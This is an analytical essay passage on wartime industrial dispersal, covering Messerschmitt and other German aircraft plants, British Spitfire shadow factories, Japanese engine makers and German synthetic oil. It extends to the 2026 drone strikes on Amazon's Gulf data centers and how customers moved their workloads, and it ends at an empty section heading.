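Until 1943, Messerschmitt believed its main plants at Augsburg and Regensburg were out of bomber range. After the raid on Regensburg on 17 August that year, the company began moving each plant's work into small factories, many in nearby woods. The August raid put Regensburg behind schedule for five months, while the much heavier attack of 25 February 1944 put it behind for only four.

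*The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes the difference to dispersal. That is plausible, but the Fighter Staff's priorities and the surviving machine tools must also have helped. Regensburg's monthly output still fell by more than two-thirds despite dispersal. Enough work remained in the old buildings for an attack on them to cut production.

The company later built more than a dozen forest factories for its Me 262 jet fighter. The one at Horgau, west of Augsburg, had 21 wooden buildings, including barracks, and 845 workers on two shifts. They assembled wings, noses and tails under green roofs beneath the treetops. A second plant nearby put the aircraft together, and pilots used the highway as a runway. The Allies spotted the runway in photographs, and their fighters destroyed many jets parked beside it, but they did not find the factories.

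At the Survey's request, Messerschmitt compared a forest factory at Gauting with an underground plant at Kematen.

| | Forest factory | Underground plant |
|---|---|---|
| Productive space achieved | 60,000 square feet | 27,000 of a planned 45,000 |
| Building time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
| Time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

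The forest factory cost about 12 marks per square foot of productive space and the underground one about 151. Only the forest factory lost time to raids, but it was producing long before the underground one was ready. Hiding worked well for small aircraft assembled from light parts. But Messerschmitt built these factories only in the last months of the war, so Allied analysts had little time to learn what to look for.

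Dispersal may also have delayed the jet. The Survey's staff thought that an established plant with people used to working together could have solved the jet's design problems sooner. The delay was probably not decisive, because the engine was not ready for regular production until June 1944.

### What dispersal cost

The Survey estimated that Germany lost the production of about 18,500 aircraft to bombing between July 1943 and December 1944, when it reported making 53,000. The Survey attributed about half of the loss to destruction at the plants and half to dispersal, counting both the move itself and the less efficient work afterward. By that estimate, dispersal reduced production by some 9,250 aircraft, or 13 percent of what the industry would have made without the bombing. The even split was only the staff's best estimate, and elsewhere in the same study they suggest that dispersal may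 have reduced production more than the destruction did.

They also concluded that the industry would probably have lost at least as many aircraft in total if it had not dispersed, but they show no calculation for this. If they are right, the direct damage would have been at least twice as great without dispersal, and Germany roughly broke even or did somewhat better by dispersing.

The expense and lost output from individual moves are better established. Junkers spent about 50 million marks on dispersing, and moving its engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen, in the Harz mountains, set output back by three months. BMW did worse after deciding in March 1944 to move engine production from Munich to a railroad tunnel in Alsace. The move took from June to September, and then the advancing Allied armies forced the company to bring everything back, which took until November. Its Munich works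 made 1,000 engines of the main type in May but only 325 in October. At the May rate, it would have made about 3,500 more engines by the end of the year. Bombers also hit the Munich works repeatedly that summer, but the Survey's staff judged that BMW had lost more engines to the move than to the earlier raids.

Even after a move, a dispersed plant needed more people. Frydag put the increase at 20 percent, mostly in transport, inspection, materials handling and scheduling. He also said these indirect workers rose from a little over 40 percent of the workforce to over 50 percent. The two estimates are consistent. A plant with 60 production workers and 40 indirect workers would have to hire 20 more indirect workers to bring their share to half, which would make its workforce 20 percent larger. Company returns for October 1944 show that 57 percent of the industry's own workers were indirect,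 so Frydag was probably not exaggerating. The airframe industry employed about 425,000 people then, and a 20 percent increase would account for about 70,000 of them.

New sites also needed their own jigs. Tank told the Air Ministry in February 1944 that the attacks had forced Focke-Wulf to spend an estimated three million hours building jigs and other tools. That is about 100 hours for every person the company employed later that year. Much of this work replaced tools the bombs had destroyed, but equipping hundreds of branch plants then added more. The shortage of toolmakers partly explains why production fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944. Each site also needed its own stock of materials.

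The industry had too few experienced managers and inspectors for so many sites. Design changes, which a single plant could introduce on one line, now had to reach many workshops at once. Output per worker fell from about 1.5 pounds of airframe a day in the summer of 1943 to 1.4 pounds in July 1944, despite much longer working hours, and then fell further. After adjusting for the size of aircraft and production runs, the Survey's staff found American plants 20 to 40 percent more productive than German ones from 1941 to 1943, and about 110 percent more productive in 1944. Part of that gap came from rapid improvement in America.

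The effect on quality is harder to establish. Göring complained that parts from different sources did not always fit and that landing wheels sometimes did not match. The Survey's staff found no conclusive evidence that production faults reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 percent, and early results from British flight tests in 1945 suggested that quality had held up. Gallant (2018), in *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing*, argues instead that dispersal, unskilled workers and forced labor left Germany with a fleet of unusable aircraft by 1945. He cites a Heinkel plant at Budzyn in Poland that produced no flyable aircraft in three years. Flight tests would not show how many aircraft were unable to fly. But a plant staffed by prisoners is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the air force did fly many of the fighters it received.

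### Underground factories and forced labor

Within a few months, German officials were demanding that production be concentrated again. Doing so in ordinary buildings would have invited attack, so they turned to underground or heavily reinforced factories. The government had already decided in August 1943 to move production of its V-weapons, the flying bomb and the long-range rocket, underground after the RAF attacked their research station. Production of jet aircraft and fighter engines followed in 1944. Builders also started on huge concrete factories with roofs 20 to 30 feet thick, two of which were about half finished when the war ended.

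Daimler-Benz moved the machine shop of its engine plant at Genshagen, near Berlin, to a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where it planned to put 2,500 machine tools and 7,000 workers. Damp air damaged the machines, opening the tunnels to dry them out made workers ill, and loose rock killed people. The mine took its electricity from the local network, so bombs that fell elsewhere interrupted work. Genshagen had made about 1,200 engines a month before American bombers hit it in the summer of 1944. It made 450 in August and no more than 700 in any month for the rest of the year.

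The managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless unless it had its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly shop, as well as covered transport. They saw little benefit in protecting one stage of production while the others remained exposed.

The Nordhausen tunnels came closest to meeting those conditions. They had over a million square feet of space, good ventilation and railroad tracks running inside. Gilbert judged them reasonably satisfactory for manufacturing. The workers were largely prisoners. On the V-weapons alone, about 3,100 Germans worked alongside 6,000 slave laborers whom the SS held in a camp at the tunnel entrance. About 20,000 people lived in that camp, behind electrified fences, in conditions that the Survey's staff called intolerable.

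The staff noted a high death rate but gave no number. The usual estimate is that about 20,000 people died, roughly one in three of those the SS sent to the Nordhausen camps, known as Mittelbau-Dora. Most of them worked on tunnels and rockets, so aircraft dispersal accounts for only some of these deaths.

Forced labor was common throughout the aircraft industry. In October 1944, 52 percent of its workers were German, 36 percent were foreign, and 12 percent were prisoners of war or Jews. If these shares held across the whole airframe workforce, about 200,000 of its workers were foreign or captive. Some foreigners had come voluntarily, but the authorities had coerced many others. The Survey's estimates of the aircraft and working hours lost to dispersal do not account for these workers' suffering, and they understate how hard it would be to repeat the German effort without coercion.

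### Dependence on the railways

Before the bombing, a fighter's wings and fuselage might travel from one building to the next, but after dispersal they often crossed Germany by train. This burdened the railroads even before the Allies attacked them. Dispersal also made it harder for companies to circulate the master jigs that kept parts interchangeable.

Allied aircraft attacked German rail yards, bridges and trains increasingly heavily in 1944. Output per worker in the aircraft industry declined substantially after July, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey attributes most of this to parts and materials that did not arrive. Assembly plants ran short of engines and components that other factories could still make, and the Survey concluded that dispersal eventually "defeated its own purpose."

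That is true of the final months but less so of 1944. Fighter production stayed high until October. Around the turn of the year the industry was still delivering about 3,200 aircraft a month, more than the monthly average for any half-year before the dispersal. Gilbert doubted that strategic bombing of transport had been very successful. He pointed out that in December 1944 the German army ran more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed rail yards to supply its offensive in the Ardennes, though this displaced civilian traffic. Aircraft supporting the advancing Allied armies did much of the damage to the railroads.

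Stocks, repairs and priority for military freight kept the subdivided industry going for months after its transport links came under attack. But it used up its reserves in that time, and when trains stopped arriving it had nothing left to assemble. Attacks on local roads and railroads ended work at the Daimler-Benz mine in the spring of 1945. A raid on a nearby railroad bridge on 23 March cut the power and damaged the water supply and the access road, but did no serious harm inside the tunnels.

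### The dispute over rising output

Germany made 25,527 aircraft in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944. Galbraith, the economist on the Survey's staff, concluded that the attacks on aircraft plants had been as useless as those on bearing plants. He argued that companies had moved their machines, managers had become more determined, and fighter production had gone up. He was right that the February raids failed to cripple the industry, but he gave the managers too much credit. Output per worker was lower in July 1944 than in July 1943, and the additional aircraft since summer 1943 came from more workers and lighter types.

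The shift to lighter types makes the rise look larger than it was. The airframe of a He 177 heavy bomber weighed 24,000 pounds, about 9.2 times as much as the 2,600-pound airframe of an Me 109 fighter. American agencies had found that the cost of an airframe rises with the two-thirds power of its weight, so the bomber's airframe would cost about 4.4 times as much. A government could therefore build about four fighter airframes in place of one heavy bomber airframe without becoming more productive. Still, most of the increase during 1944 was real. Between February and July, output grew by 109 percent in numbers and 98 percent in weight.

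Defenders of the bombing reply that production would have risen even more without it. The Survey's estimate of 18,500 lost aircraft rests on this argument, because its staff compared actual output with the targets in German programs. The result depends heavily on which program one uses. The October 1943 program set a target of 3,327 single-engine fighters for July 1944, but in December Hitler cut it to 2,933 to save materials for heavy bombers. Actual output that summer was about 2,600 a month, 21 percent below the first target and 10 percent below the second. Comparisons for late 1944 are even less reliable, because the Survey's own staff described the programs issued from July onward as fantasies.

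A deeper problem with this method is that Germany planned so many fighters largely because it was being bombed. Without the bombing, it might have kept making bombers or given the materials to the army. The estimate therefore shows roughly how far bombing kept the industry below its plans, but not how many fighters Germany would have built if it had not been bombed.

Another reply is that aircraft are only useful with pilots and fuel. German records, which are incomplete and partly inconsistent, show 307 fighters lost in the west in January 1944, between 456 and 533 in February, and 567 in March. In February 774 airmen were killed or missing. Germany lost just over 2,100 aircraft of all types on all fronts that month, about as many as its factories delivered. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the air battles probably did more than the damage to factories to give the Allies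 control of the air. The raids contributed even where the bombs missed, because German fighters came up to defend the plants. A fuel shortage later kept many new aircraft on the ground.

Some critics doubt the 1944 totals. Frydag repeatedly asked why his industry was making such efforts when the number of aircraft in service hardly changed. Saur had good reason to inflate his results, and he exaggerated elsewhere, claiming to have cut the number of aircraft models from 45 to nine, which the production records do not support. But heavy losses explain much of why the number in service hardly changed, even if the totals are accurate, and the shortage of spare parts that Saur's methods caused may explain more. The totals could be somewhat too high, but they would have to be wrong by more than a third to erase the increase over 1943.

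The evidence is strong enough to reject both the Allied belief in 1944 that the industry was crippled and Galbraith's view that attacking it achieved nothing. In March, three months before the Allied landings in Normandy, output at Regensburg alone was 300 aircraft a month below its January rate. The national loss was probably in the thousands, but the records are not enough to determine whether it was closer to 5,000 or 18,000, or to fully separate the effect of dispersal from that of the industry's unused capacity. The American air forces dropped about seven times as many tons of bombs on aircraft plants between March and August 1944 as they had in February, but production kept rising until July. By then Germany had dispersed the plants, but it had also added second shifts and lengthened working hours, which an industry already at full capacity could not have done.

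## Spitfires, Japanese aircraft engines and German synthetic oil

German aircraft makers dispersed in the middle of a bombing campaign, but they had idle capacity and their work was fairly easy to divide. It is hard to tell from their record how much dispersal depends on starting early, or what happens when a factory's work is difficult to divide. Other wartime industries provide some evidence on both points. Britain began duplicating its aircraft plants three years before the war. Japan's engine makers mostly waited until bombers were hitting their factories. Germany's synthetic oil plants would have been hard to split up at any time.

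### Britain's shadow factories

In 1936 the British government began paying for "shadow factories," in which car companies built aircraft and engines designed by established aircraft firms. Heritage Calling (2021), the blog of the public body Historic England, attributes them partly to concern that bombers could hit the existing plants. Ritchie, in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, gives a different reason for the first scheme. The government wanted to finish a rearmament program by March 1939, and the Air Ministry did not think the aircraft firms could build enough by then. Ritchie worked from ministry and company archives, so he is probably right that the scheme was originally meant to expand production and that protection from bombing was at first a side benefit.

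The first engine scheme used dispersal by subdivision. Seven car companies, two of which soon left, agreed to make one section each of the Bristol Mercury engine. This avoided duplicating tools when British toolmakers were already overstretched. One Air Ministry official objected that the arrangement would be cumbersome and vulnerable to air attack, but his superiors accepted it because it was the fastest way to get engines.

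For airframes, the ministry duplicated whole plants. Each new plant was self-contained, with enough jigs and tools to build aircraft in unlimited numbers. This was expensive, and the design could go out of date before the factory was ready. Austin equipped itself on this scale to build 1,000 Battle bombers, but the Battle was obsolete by the time the shadow factories started production in 1938.

The most important duplicate plant for the Spitfire fighter was at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. The Nuffield organization, a car manufacturer, agreed in 1938 to run a factory there that could build 240 Spitfires a month. On 20 May 1940, with the factory still in trouble, Lord Beaverbrook, the new minister of aircraft production, told the armaments company Vickers-Armstrong to take over. Vickers managers found that the tooling was incomplete and that the system for tracking work through the machine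 shop had broken down. They ordered 24 more jigs for the wings alone. Between July and September the factory delivered an average of 39 Spitfires a month, about a sixth of its planned capacity.

### Dispersing the Southampton works

Most Spitfires still came from the Woolston and Itchen works in Southampton, run by Supermarine, the company that had designed the aircraft. German bombers hit Supermarine on 24 and 26 September 1940, according to a memorial recorded by Imperial War Museums. The raids killed 37 Supermarine workers at the two plants, according to Hall's *Chattis Hill*. Ritchie writes that the direct damage was confined to buildings and unfinished aircraft, so the machine tools largely survived, as they later did in Germany. Beaverbrook visited and ordered the company to abandon both works.

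Supermarine had begun to requisition premises before the raids, according to *Spitfire Production Sites*, a guide by the local history project Spitfire Makers. One was a drying shed at a brickworks in Bishop's Waltham, which became a parts store in early 1940. After the raids the company took over garages, laundries, warehouses and bus stations, sometimes with help from Beaverbrook's officials when owners resisted. Great British Life counts more than 60 sites with 1.4 million square feet of floor space, or about 23,000 square feet each. They were clustered around Southampton, Winchester, Salisbury, Trowbridge, Newbury and Reading, which kept the distances between them fairly short.

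Some of the work needed no more than a garage. At Austin House Garage in Southampton, workers covered rudders and ailerons with treated fabric, sealed fuel tanks against bullets and made the leading edges of wings. The garage also trained new employees. Its manager, Frances Penton, was the only woman in charge of a dispersal site, and most of her workers were women too.

Official delivery figures that Ritchie reproduces show the effect of the raids and the move. The table gives monthly averages for 1940.

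| Factory | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 121 | 59 |
| Castle Bromwich | 39 | 76 |
| Both | 160 | 135 |

Deliveries from Southampton fell by half, but total Spitfire deliveries fell by only 16 percent because Castle Bromwich nearly doubled its output. The 16 percent figure understates the harm from the raids, because Castle Bromwich was growing anyway as Vickers fixed the factory's problems. If Southampton had kept up its summer rate, the two factories together would have delivered about 197 Spitfires a month, and actual deliveries were 31 percent below that.

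Accounts differ widely on how long recovery took. Hall writes that deliveries slowed for about three weeks, with no real harm because the air force had Spitfires in storage. Ritchie finds that the raids and their consequences almost halved Supermarine's output until March 1941. Stored aircraft could have kept the squadrons supplied for a while, but a three-week delay would not have halved deliveries for a quarter. Six months is the better estimate of production's recovery time. In March 1941 Supermarine's manager complained that the company had to introduce a new version of the Spitfire just as it was recovering from the dispersal.

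Labour problems and low stocks slowed the recovery. Supermarine's workforce shrank from 3,660 to 3,079, many of those who stayed were salvaging wreckage, and the company struggled to transfer skilled men to the new sites. The aircraft industry had also run down its stocks to build as many fighters as possible during the Battle of Britain. Before the battle, the Air Ministry had told firms to devote 15 to 20 percent of output to spare parts, but during it spare parts made up less than 6 percent. In 1944, German aircraft firms tried to stockpile parts before they moved, which Supermarine had had little chance to do.

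### What dispersal cost Britain

Beaverbrook extended dispersal to the whole aircraft industry, and by December 1941 dispersed factories made up 23 percent of the floor space used to build airframes. New buildings and equipment for them cost £11 million, as much as the Air Ministry had authorized for all the shadow factories between March 1936 and December 1938.

Dispersal also required more people who did not work directly on aircraft. At the Vickers-Armstrong plant at Weybridge, near London, the total workforce grew by 67 percent between 1940 and 1943, but the production workforce grew by only 35 percent, so production workers' share of the total fell by about a fifth. Frydag's estimates for the German aircraft industry imply a slightly smaller drop.

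A factory could run short of parts even when it had duplicate suppliers. In May 1941 Fairey lacked a part for the Beaufighter aircraft that two Bristol factories had in abundance. Hawker and Gloster both built the Hurricane fighter, but each depended on parts from the other, so a shortage at one could cut output at both. When Gloster began to build the Typhoon, officials gave each company the machinery to work independently.

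Ritchie concludes that dispersal made the industry virtually immune to air attack. This is hard to test, because Germany moved most of its bombers east in the first half of 1941 to invade the Soviet Union. Spitfire production also became concentrated again. Castle Bromwich eventually built more than half of the roughly 22,000 Spitfires, according to Spitfire Makers, though it made only about half of each aircraft itself. Sustained bombing of that one factory in 1943 could have done more harm than the Southampton raids did in 1940. In August 1940 its managers estimated that fear of bombing alone had cut the night shift's efficiency to between 50 and 60 percent of the day shift's.

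Still, Britain dispersed under fairly easy conditions. A second Spitfire factory was already running, the company had some premises, and the bombers did not keep returning to each new workshop. Japan's engine makers had none of these advantages to the same degree.

### Japan's late dispersal

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey explains in its summary report on the Pacific war that Japan put off dispersal because its forces constantly needed more aircraft. Japan had entered the war with an inadequate production program, as the Survey also notes, so it could not easily stop machines for a move. British officials had made a similar choice in the summer of 1940, when they delayed equipping new factories and took 468 machines from one engine program to speed up another, but they did this for only a few months. Japan kept putting off dispersal until the bombers arrived.

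Early in their campaign against Japan's home industry, American B-29 bombers concentrated on aircraft factories, especially those that made engines. They hit the main engine plants so hard and so often that the Japanese expected to lose all of them. The companies then hurried their machines to tunnels and scattered buildings that were not ready. Many of the necessary roads, railroad spurs and power connections did not exist yet.

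These omissions mattered more for engines than they would have for Spitfire wing edges. An engine factory needs a steady supply of heavy castings and forgings, and electricity for hundreds of machine tools, which are useless in a tunnel without power. Supermarine could move some of its work into a garage that already had a road, lights and a roof, whereas a Japanese firm moving into a hillside had to build most of these before it could make any parts.

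Military depots, some of which also produced engines, generally moved a little earlier than private firms. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that the Army Air Arsenal began moving its engine section from Tachikawa to Kanazawa in August 1944, before any air attack nearby. A naval depot at Omura started to disperse that October, after B-29s based in China had bombed it. Another naval depot, at Hiro, had elaborate plans by early 1944 but did not begin to move until January 1945, so until then its plans, like the German Air Ministry's unused plan of 1942, gave no protection.

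Engine output was already falling before the hurried moves because Japan was short of the special metals that engines require. Bomb damage and dispersal then made the decline worse. These effects are hard to separate because the scarcest resource limits an engine maker's output. For example, a plant that can make 100 engines a month but has metal for only 70 will make 70. If it then moves half its machines, output falls to 50. The move reduced output by only 20 engines a month, though someone comparing 50 with 100 would blame it for the whole loss. Extra metal would not have raised output until the machines were running again.

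The figures in this example are invented, but the same problem applies to any estimate for Japan. Some of the 1944 drop in production would have happened without any bombing or dispersal. But by 1945, ending the metal shortage would have done little for a plant whose machines were in a tunnel without power.

Direct damage complicates the question further, because the bombing both destroyed capacity and caused the moves. A hasty move should be compared with leaving the machines in a plant that bombers kept attacking, and by then moving may have been the better of two bad choices. Japan's avoidable mistake was failing to prepare the new sites earlier, when it could have dug tunnels, laid track and connected power while the engine makers kept working in their old buildings. That would have used labor, cement and steel that Japan badly needed elsewhere, but the machine tools would have had to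 stop production only for the final move.

### German synthetic oil

Germany had little crude oil of its own and made much of its fuel from coal, mainly by hydrogenation, in which coal reacts with hydrogen under high pressure to form synthetic petroleum. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes how the chemical company BASF made this process commercially practical at its Leuna plant from the mid-1920s. By 1943 hydrogenation supplied 3.4 million of the 7.5 million tons of fuel and lubricants that Germany produced, according to 429 Squadron's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*.

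A hydrogenation plant was much harder to divide than an aircraft factory. Pipes continuously carried gases and hot liquids between the equipment that made hydrogen, the compressors that raised the pressure, the thick steel reactors, and the columns that separated the products. Trucks could carry a Spitfire wing to the next town to be attached, but they had no practical way to carry a constant flow of high-pressure hydrogen. A small plant at a separate site would have needed its own set of nearly all this equipment, along with coal, water and a large power supply.

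The piping also connected the oil plants to other industries. Schkopau, the largest synthetic rubber plant, got its hydrogen from Leuna, so it stopped producing when Leuna did. Two synthetic plants made 60 percent of Germany's nitrogen, which it needed for explosives and fertilizer. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year, and the Germans eventually filled some shells partly with rock salt.

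The Allies began their main campaign against the synthetic oil plants on 12 May 1944 and struck again on 28 May. They increased the attacks after the Normandy landings in June and had hit every major plant by July. Germany got all its aviation gasoline from thirteen plants, apart from a small amount from three others that opened that year. The output figures, in tons per month, come from the industry's records, which the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found to be almost complete.

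| 1944 | Aviation gasoline | All products of the synthetic plants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 175,000 (April) | 310,000 (average) |
| June | – | 107,000 |
| July | 30,000 | – |
| September | 5,000 | 17,000 |

Output recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed far below its old level. Consumption had exceeded production since May, and within six months Germany had nearly exhausted its stocks. The air force cut pilot training, and engine makers shortened the final test run for new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour.

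The capture of natural resources by Allied armies may explain part of Germany's overall fuel collapse, but it cannot explain the loss of aviation gasoline. Parramore's *The Combined Bomber Offensive’s Destruction of Germany’s Refined-Fuels Industry* notes that some revisionist historians attribute the collapse to these captures. Romanian and Hungarian oil fields provided about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943, and the Soviet army took the Romanian ones in August 1944. But aviation gasoline came from plants in Germany, and its output had already dropped by 83 percent in July. Freeman, Lewin and Mason see no consensus on how far bombing as a whole held back the German war effort, but they too hold it responsible for the acute fuel shortage.

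### The Geilenberg program and the raids on Leuna

Speer told Hitler after the first raid that persistent attacks would soon end fuel production. The government appointed Edmund Geilenberg as commissioner for the oil plants and gave him priority over other users of workers and materials. He employed as many as 350,000 men to repair the plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. That was about four-fifths as many people as the airframe industry employed.

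Several thousand workers quickly got Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, partly running again after the first attack, but the bombers kept returning, and the plant usually recovered less each time.

| Attacks on Leuna | Return to production | Highest output before the next major setback |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | About 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 3 June | 75 percent of capacity in early July |
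| 7 July | 2 days | 53 percent on 19 July |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35 percent on 27 July |
| 28 July to 7 October (seven attacks) | 14 October | 28 percent on 20 November |
| November and December (six heavy attacks) | – | 15 percent in January 1945 |

The defenders relied heavily on hardening. Smoke screens hid the plant, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell* says at least 1,700 antiaircraft guns surrounded it. American crews regarded the plant as their most dangerous target. Smoke, guns and bad weather made the bombing less accurate but did not stop the attacks.

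A simple calculation shows why the frequency of attacks mattered. After the attack of 28 May, Leuna took a little over five weeks to reach 75 percent of capacity, so at a steady pace it would have needed about 50 days to recover fully. It was attacked 22 times in about a year, or roughly every 17 days. If each attack stopped production and repairs went at the same pace, the plant would reach about a third of capacity before the next attack and average about a sixth. With 100 days between attacks, it would average 75 percent. Leuna actually averaged 9 percent, less than the calculated sixth, probably because damage accumulated and crews had to patch equipment that earlier raids had weakened.

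Geilenberg's other task was to get production out of the bombers' reach. His engineers designed about 13 types of underground plant, according to *CIOS evaluation report 79*, from the Allies' Combined Intelligence Objectives Subcommittee. They also put small plants where bomber crews were unlikely to look. A summary in the Fischer-Tropsch Archive records that British investigators found four hidden oil plants in disused quarries around Brilon and Bredelar in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Small oil plants could evidently be hidden, but a few of them could not replace Leuna.

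Neither the dispersal nor the underground building was complete when Germany surrendered. The program had begun only after the first raids, and its builders needed the same pipes, compressors and skilled fitters as the crews repairing the old plants. They also competed with other underground projects. Shepherd, in *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, counts at least 25 that the Germans were planning or building at the same time, some of which used concentration camp prisoners. Geilenberg had less than a year for the work, and even Messerschmitt's much simpler underground aircraft plant at Kematen was still unfinished after ten months.

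Repair was probably the right priority in the summer of 1944, because it produced fuel within days, while a tunnel plant would not have produced any until 1945. But each repaired plant became a target again. Workers had a bitter saying that they rebuilt the plants today so that the bombers could come again tomorrow.

### Timing, divisibility and repeated attack

| | Start of dispersal | How easily the work could be divided | Attacks | Result |
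|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Spitfires | Second plant from 1938, small sites from early 1940 | Easily | Two damaging raids in three days, with little follow-up | Southampton output halved for about six months, total deliveries down 16 percent |
| Japanese engines | Mostly after heavy raids had begun | With difficulty, and only at sites with power and transport | Heavy and persistent | An existing decline grew worse |
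| German synthetic fuel | After the first raids of May 1944 | Hardly at all | Frequent, including 22 on Leuna | Aviation gasoline down 97 percent in five months |

Britain had the best conditions on every factor compared here, so its success cannot all be due to an early start. The early start helped most clearly at Castle Bromwich, which took about two years to become useful. If the government had approved the factory only after the Southampton raids, it would have contributed little before late 1942. Garages and laundries could be put to use more quickly, and Supermarine took over many of them after the raids. This worked because much of the work was light and the bombing left the company enough time to settle in.

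Japan might well have done better if it had started dispersing earlier. Its engine makers could move their machines, and they lacked mainly construction that they could have begun in 1943. An earlier start would have helped Germany's oil producers less. Germany could have built more small plants before the war, but each would have needed its own hydrogen supply, compressors and power, at a much higher cost per ton of fuel. Once a large plant was running, nobody could turn it into ten small ones by moving the equipment.

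Yet a plant that is hard to divide can survive if the attackers leave it alone after a raid. American bombers hit the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls in June 1943 and closed it for a month. It was back to 72 percent of capacity after three months and to full production after seven. Hüls, a large chemical plant, had not dispersed. Like Schweinfurt during the four-month pause in raids there, it recovered because the bombers left it alone. Hüls lost much of its output again in the summer of 1944, when raids knocked out the oil plants that supplied its gas.

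Dividing production among more plants reduces how often each is raided, because an attacker can make only so many raids. If the other twelve synthetic plants had been attacked as often as Leuna, Germany would have needed about six times as many plants, or nearly 80, each producing a sixth as much, to stretch the interval between raids on each from 17 days to 100. This calculation assumes that the Allies could find them all and that one raid could stop a small plant for as long as a large one. Aircraft makers managed a larger split than this in 1944. Thirteen oil plants, though in different parts of the country, were too few against an air force that could reach them all within two months and then start again.

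## The Gulf: Amazon's damaged data centers and the redesigned Emirati AI campus

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Most customers coped by copying their data to another country and carrying on there. Businesses that rent computers from a cloud company can usually move their work quickly in this way, whereas a German oil producer in the summer of 1944 had no quick way to move its work out of a bombed plant. More than seven months after the attack, Amazon had not restored normal service. By then the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was reconsidering how to build a much larger AI site.

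### How the data centers failed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, divides its data centers into regions, and each region into availability zones of one or more data centers. If one zone loses power, the others should keep the region running, so the design is a form of dispersal by duplication. The UAE region had three zones.

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon reported on the afternoon of 1 March that objects had struck a data center in one UAE zone and started a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). In updates quoted by 404 Media, Amazon said firefighters had shut off power to the building and its generators. By the next morning, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain had also lost power.

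Amazon was slow to grasp how bad the damage was, or at least to admit it. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the company's timestamped updates on Bahrain. On the morning of 2 March, Amazon blamed a "localized power issue" and expected recovery to take many hours. By the afternoon it expected at least a day. That night it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting, and now expected a "prolonged" recovery.

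Virtual servers, file storage, databases and the customers' control console all became unreliable. The third UAE zone kept working, but some services there had problems because they depended on the two damaged zones, much as Hawker and Gloster had depended on each other for Hurricane parts. By 3 March customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files, according to the copy of Amazon's updates in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, but full access to older files depended on repairs to the damaged infrastructure.

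Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, argues that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, as with ordinary equipment faults, the chance of losing two or more zones in the same year is about 0.03 percent. Adding a 1 percent chance of a war in which the enemy hits two zones makes the total risk more than 30 times as high. Duplicate sites that protect against accidents may still be close enough together for one attacker to reach them all.

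On 23 March, after the attacks early that month, Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region again, though Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed a direct hit. In April a second Bahrain zone failed, and the whole region became unavailable. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that on 30 April the company said restoring operations in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months, and it suspended billing. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 UAE services that Amazon still listed as disrupted.

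### What customers lost and how they moved

On 15 September Amazon announced that some customer data was permanently lost. In the UAE it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the zone struck on 1 March. In Bahrain it could not restore data that customers had kept only in that region, because the damage had spread across several zones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the lost data as held at two facilities, which understates the loss in Bahrain. Amazon's updates do not give the amount of data lost or the number of customers affected.

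By the evening of 2 March, less than a day after the first errors in Bahrain, Amazon was advising customers there to consider backups outside the region. In its September update, it said that most of its Bahrain customers had moved before the second zone failed. It had earlier said that a large number were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

The software company Kong was among the quickest to respond. On 2 March, its engineers set up a read-only copy of part of its service in another region, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers' systems could connect to the copy that day but could not yet change their settings. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, which cites Amazon's April estimate, that workloads still in Bahrain could no longer move or recover from backups there. It urged customers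 with workloads in the UAE to move them out at once.

The interval between the first and second failures in Bahrain gave Amazon's customers time to move, as the pause between the Schweinfurt raids had given VKF. VKF moved about a quarter of its machines in 133 days. Most of Amazon's Bahrain customers moved within weeks, because they left the machines behind and rented others already running in Europe, Asia or the United States. A company that lost a gigawatt AI site could copy its models elsewhere just as easily, but it would be unlikely to find another gigawatt of idle chips.

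Repair was slow by wartime standards. Hüls, the synthetic rubber plant, was back to full production seven months after the raid that closed it. After a similar time, Amazon was still replacing its UAE equipment and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Its September update also listed the third UAE zone, which had kept working in March, as affected. Servers probably survive fire and water less well than grinding machines do, but other factors must also have slowed the repairs. The war continued, and new equipment had to reach the Gulf while the Strait of Hormuz was closed. Amazon also had less reason to hurry than Speer did, because it could serve most of the displaced customers from elsewhere.

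### The redesigned campus

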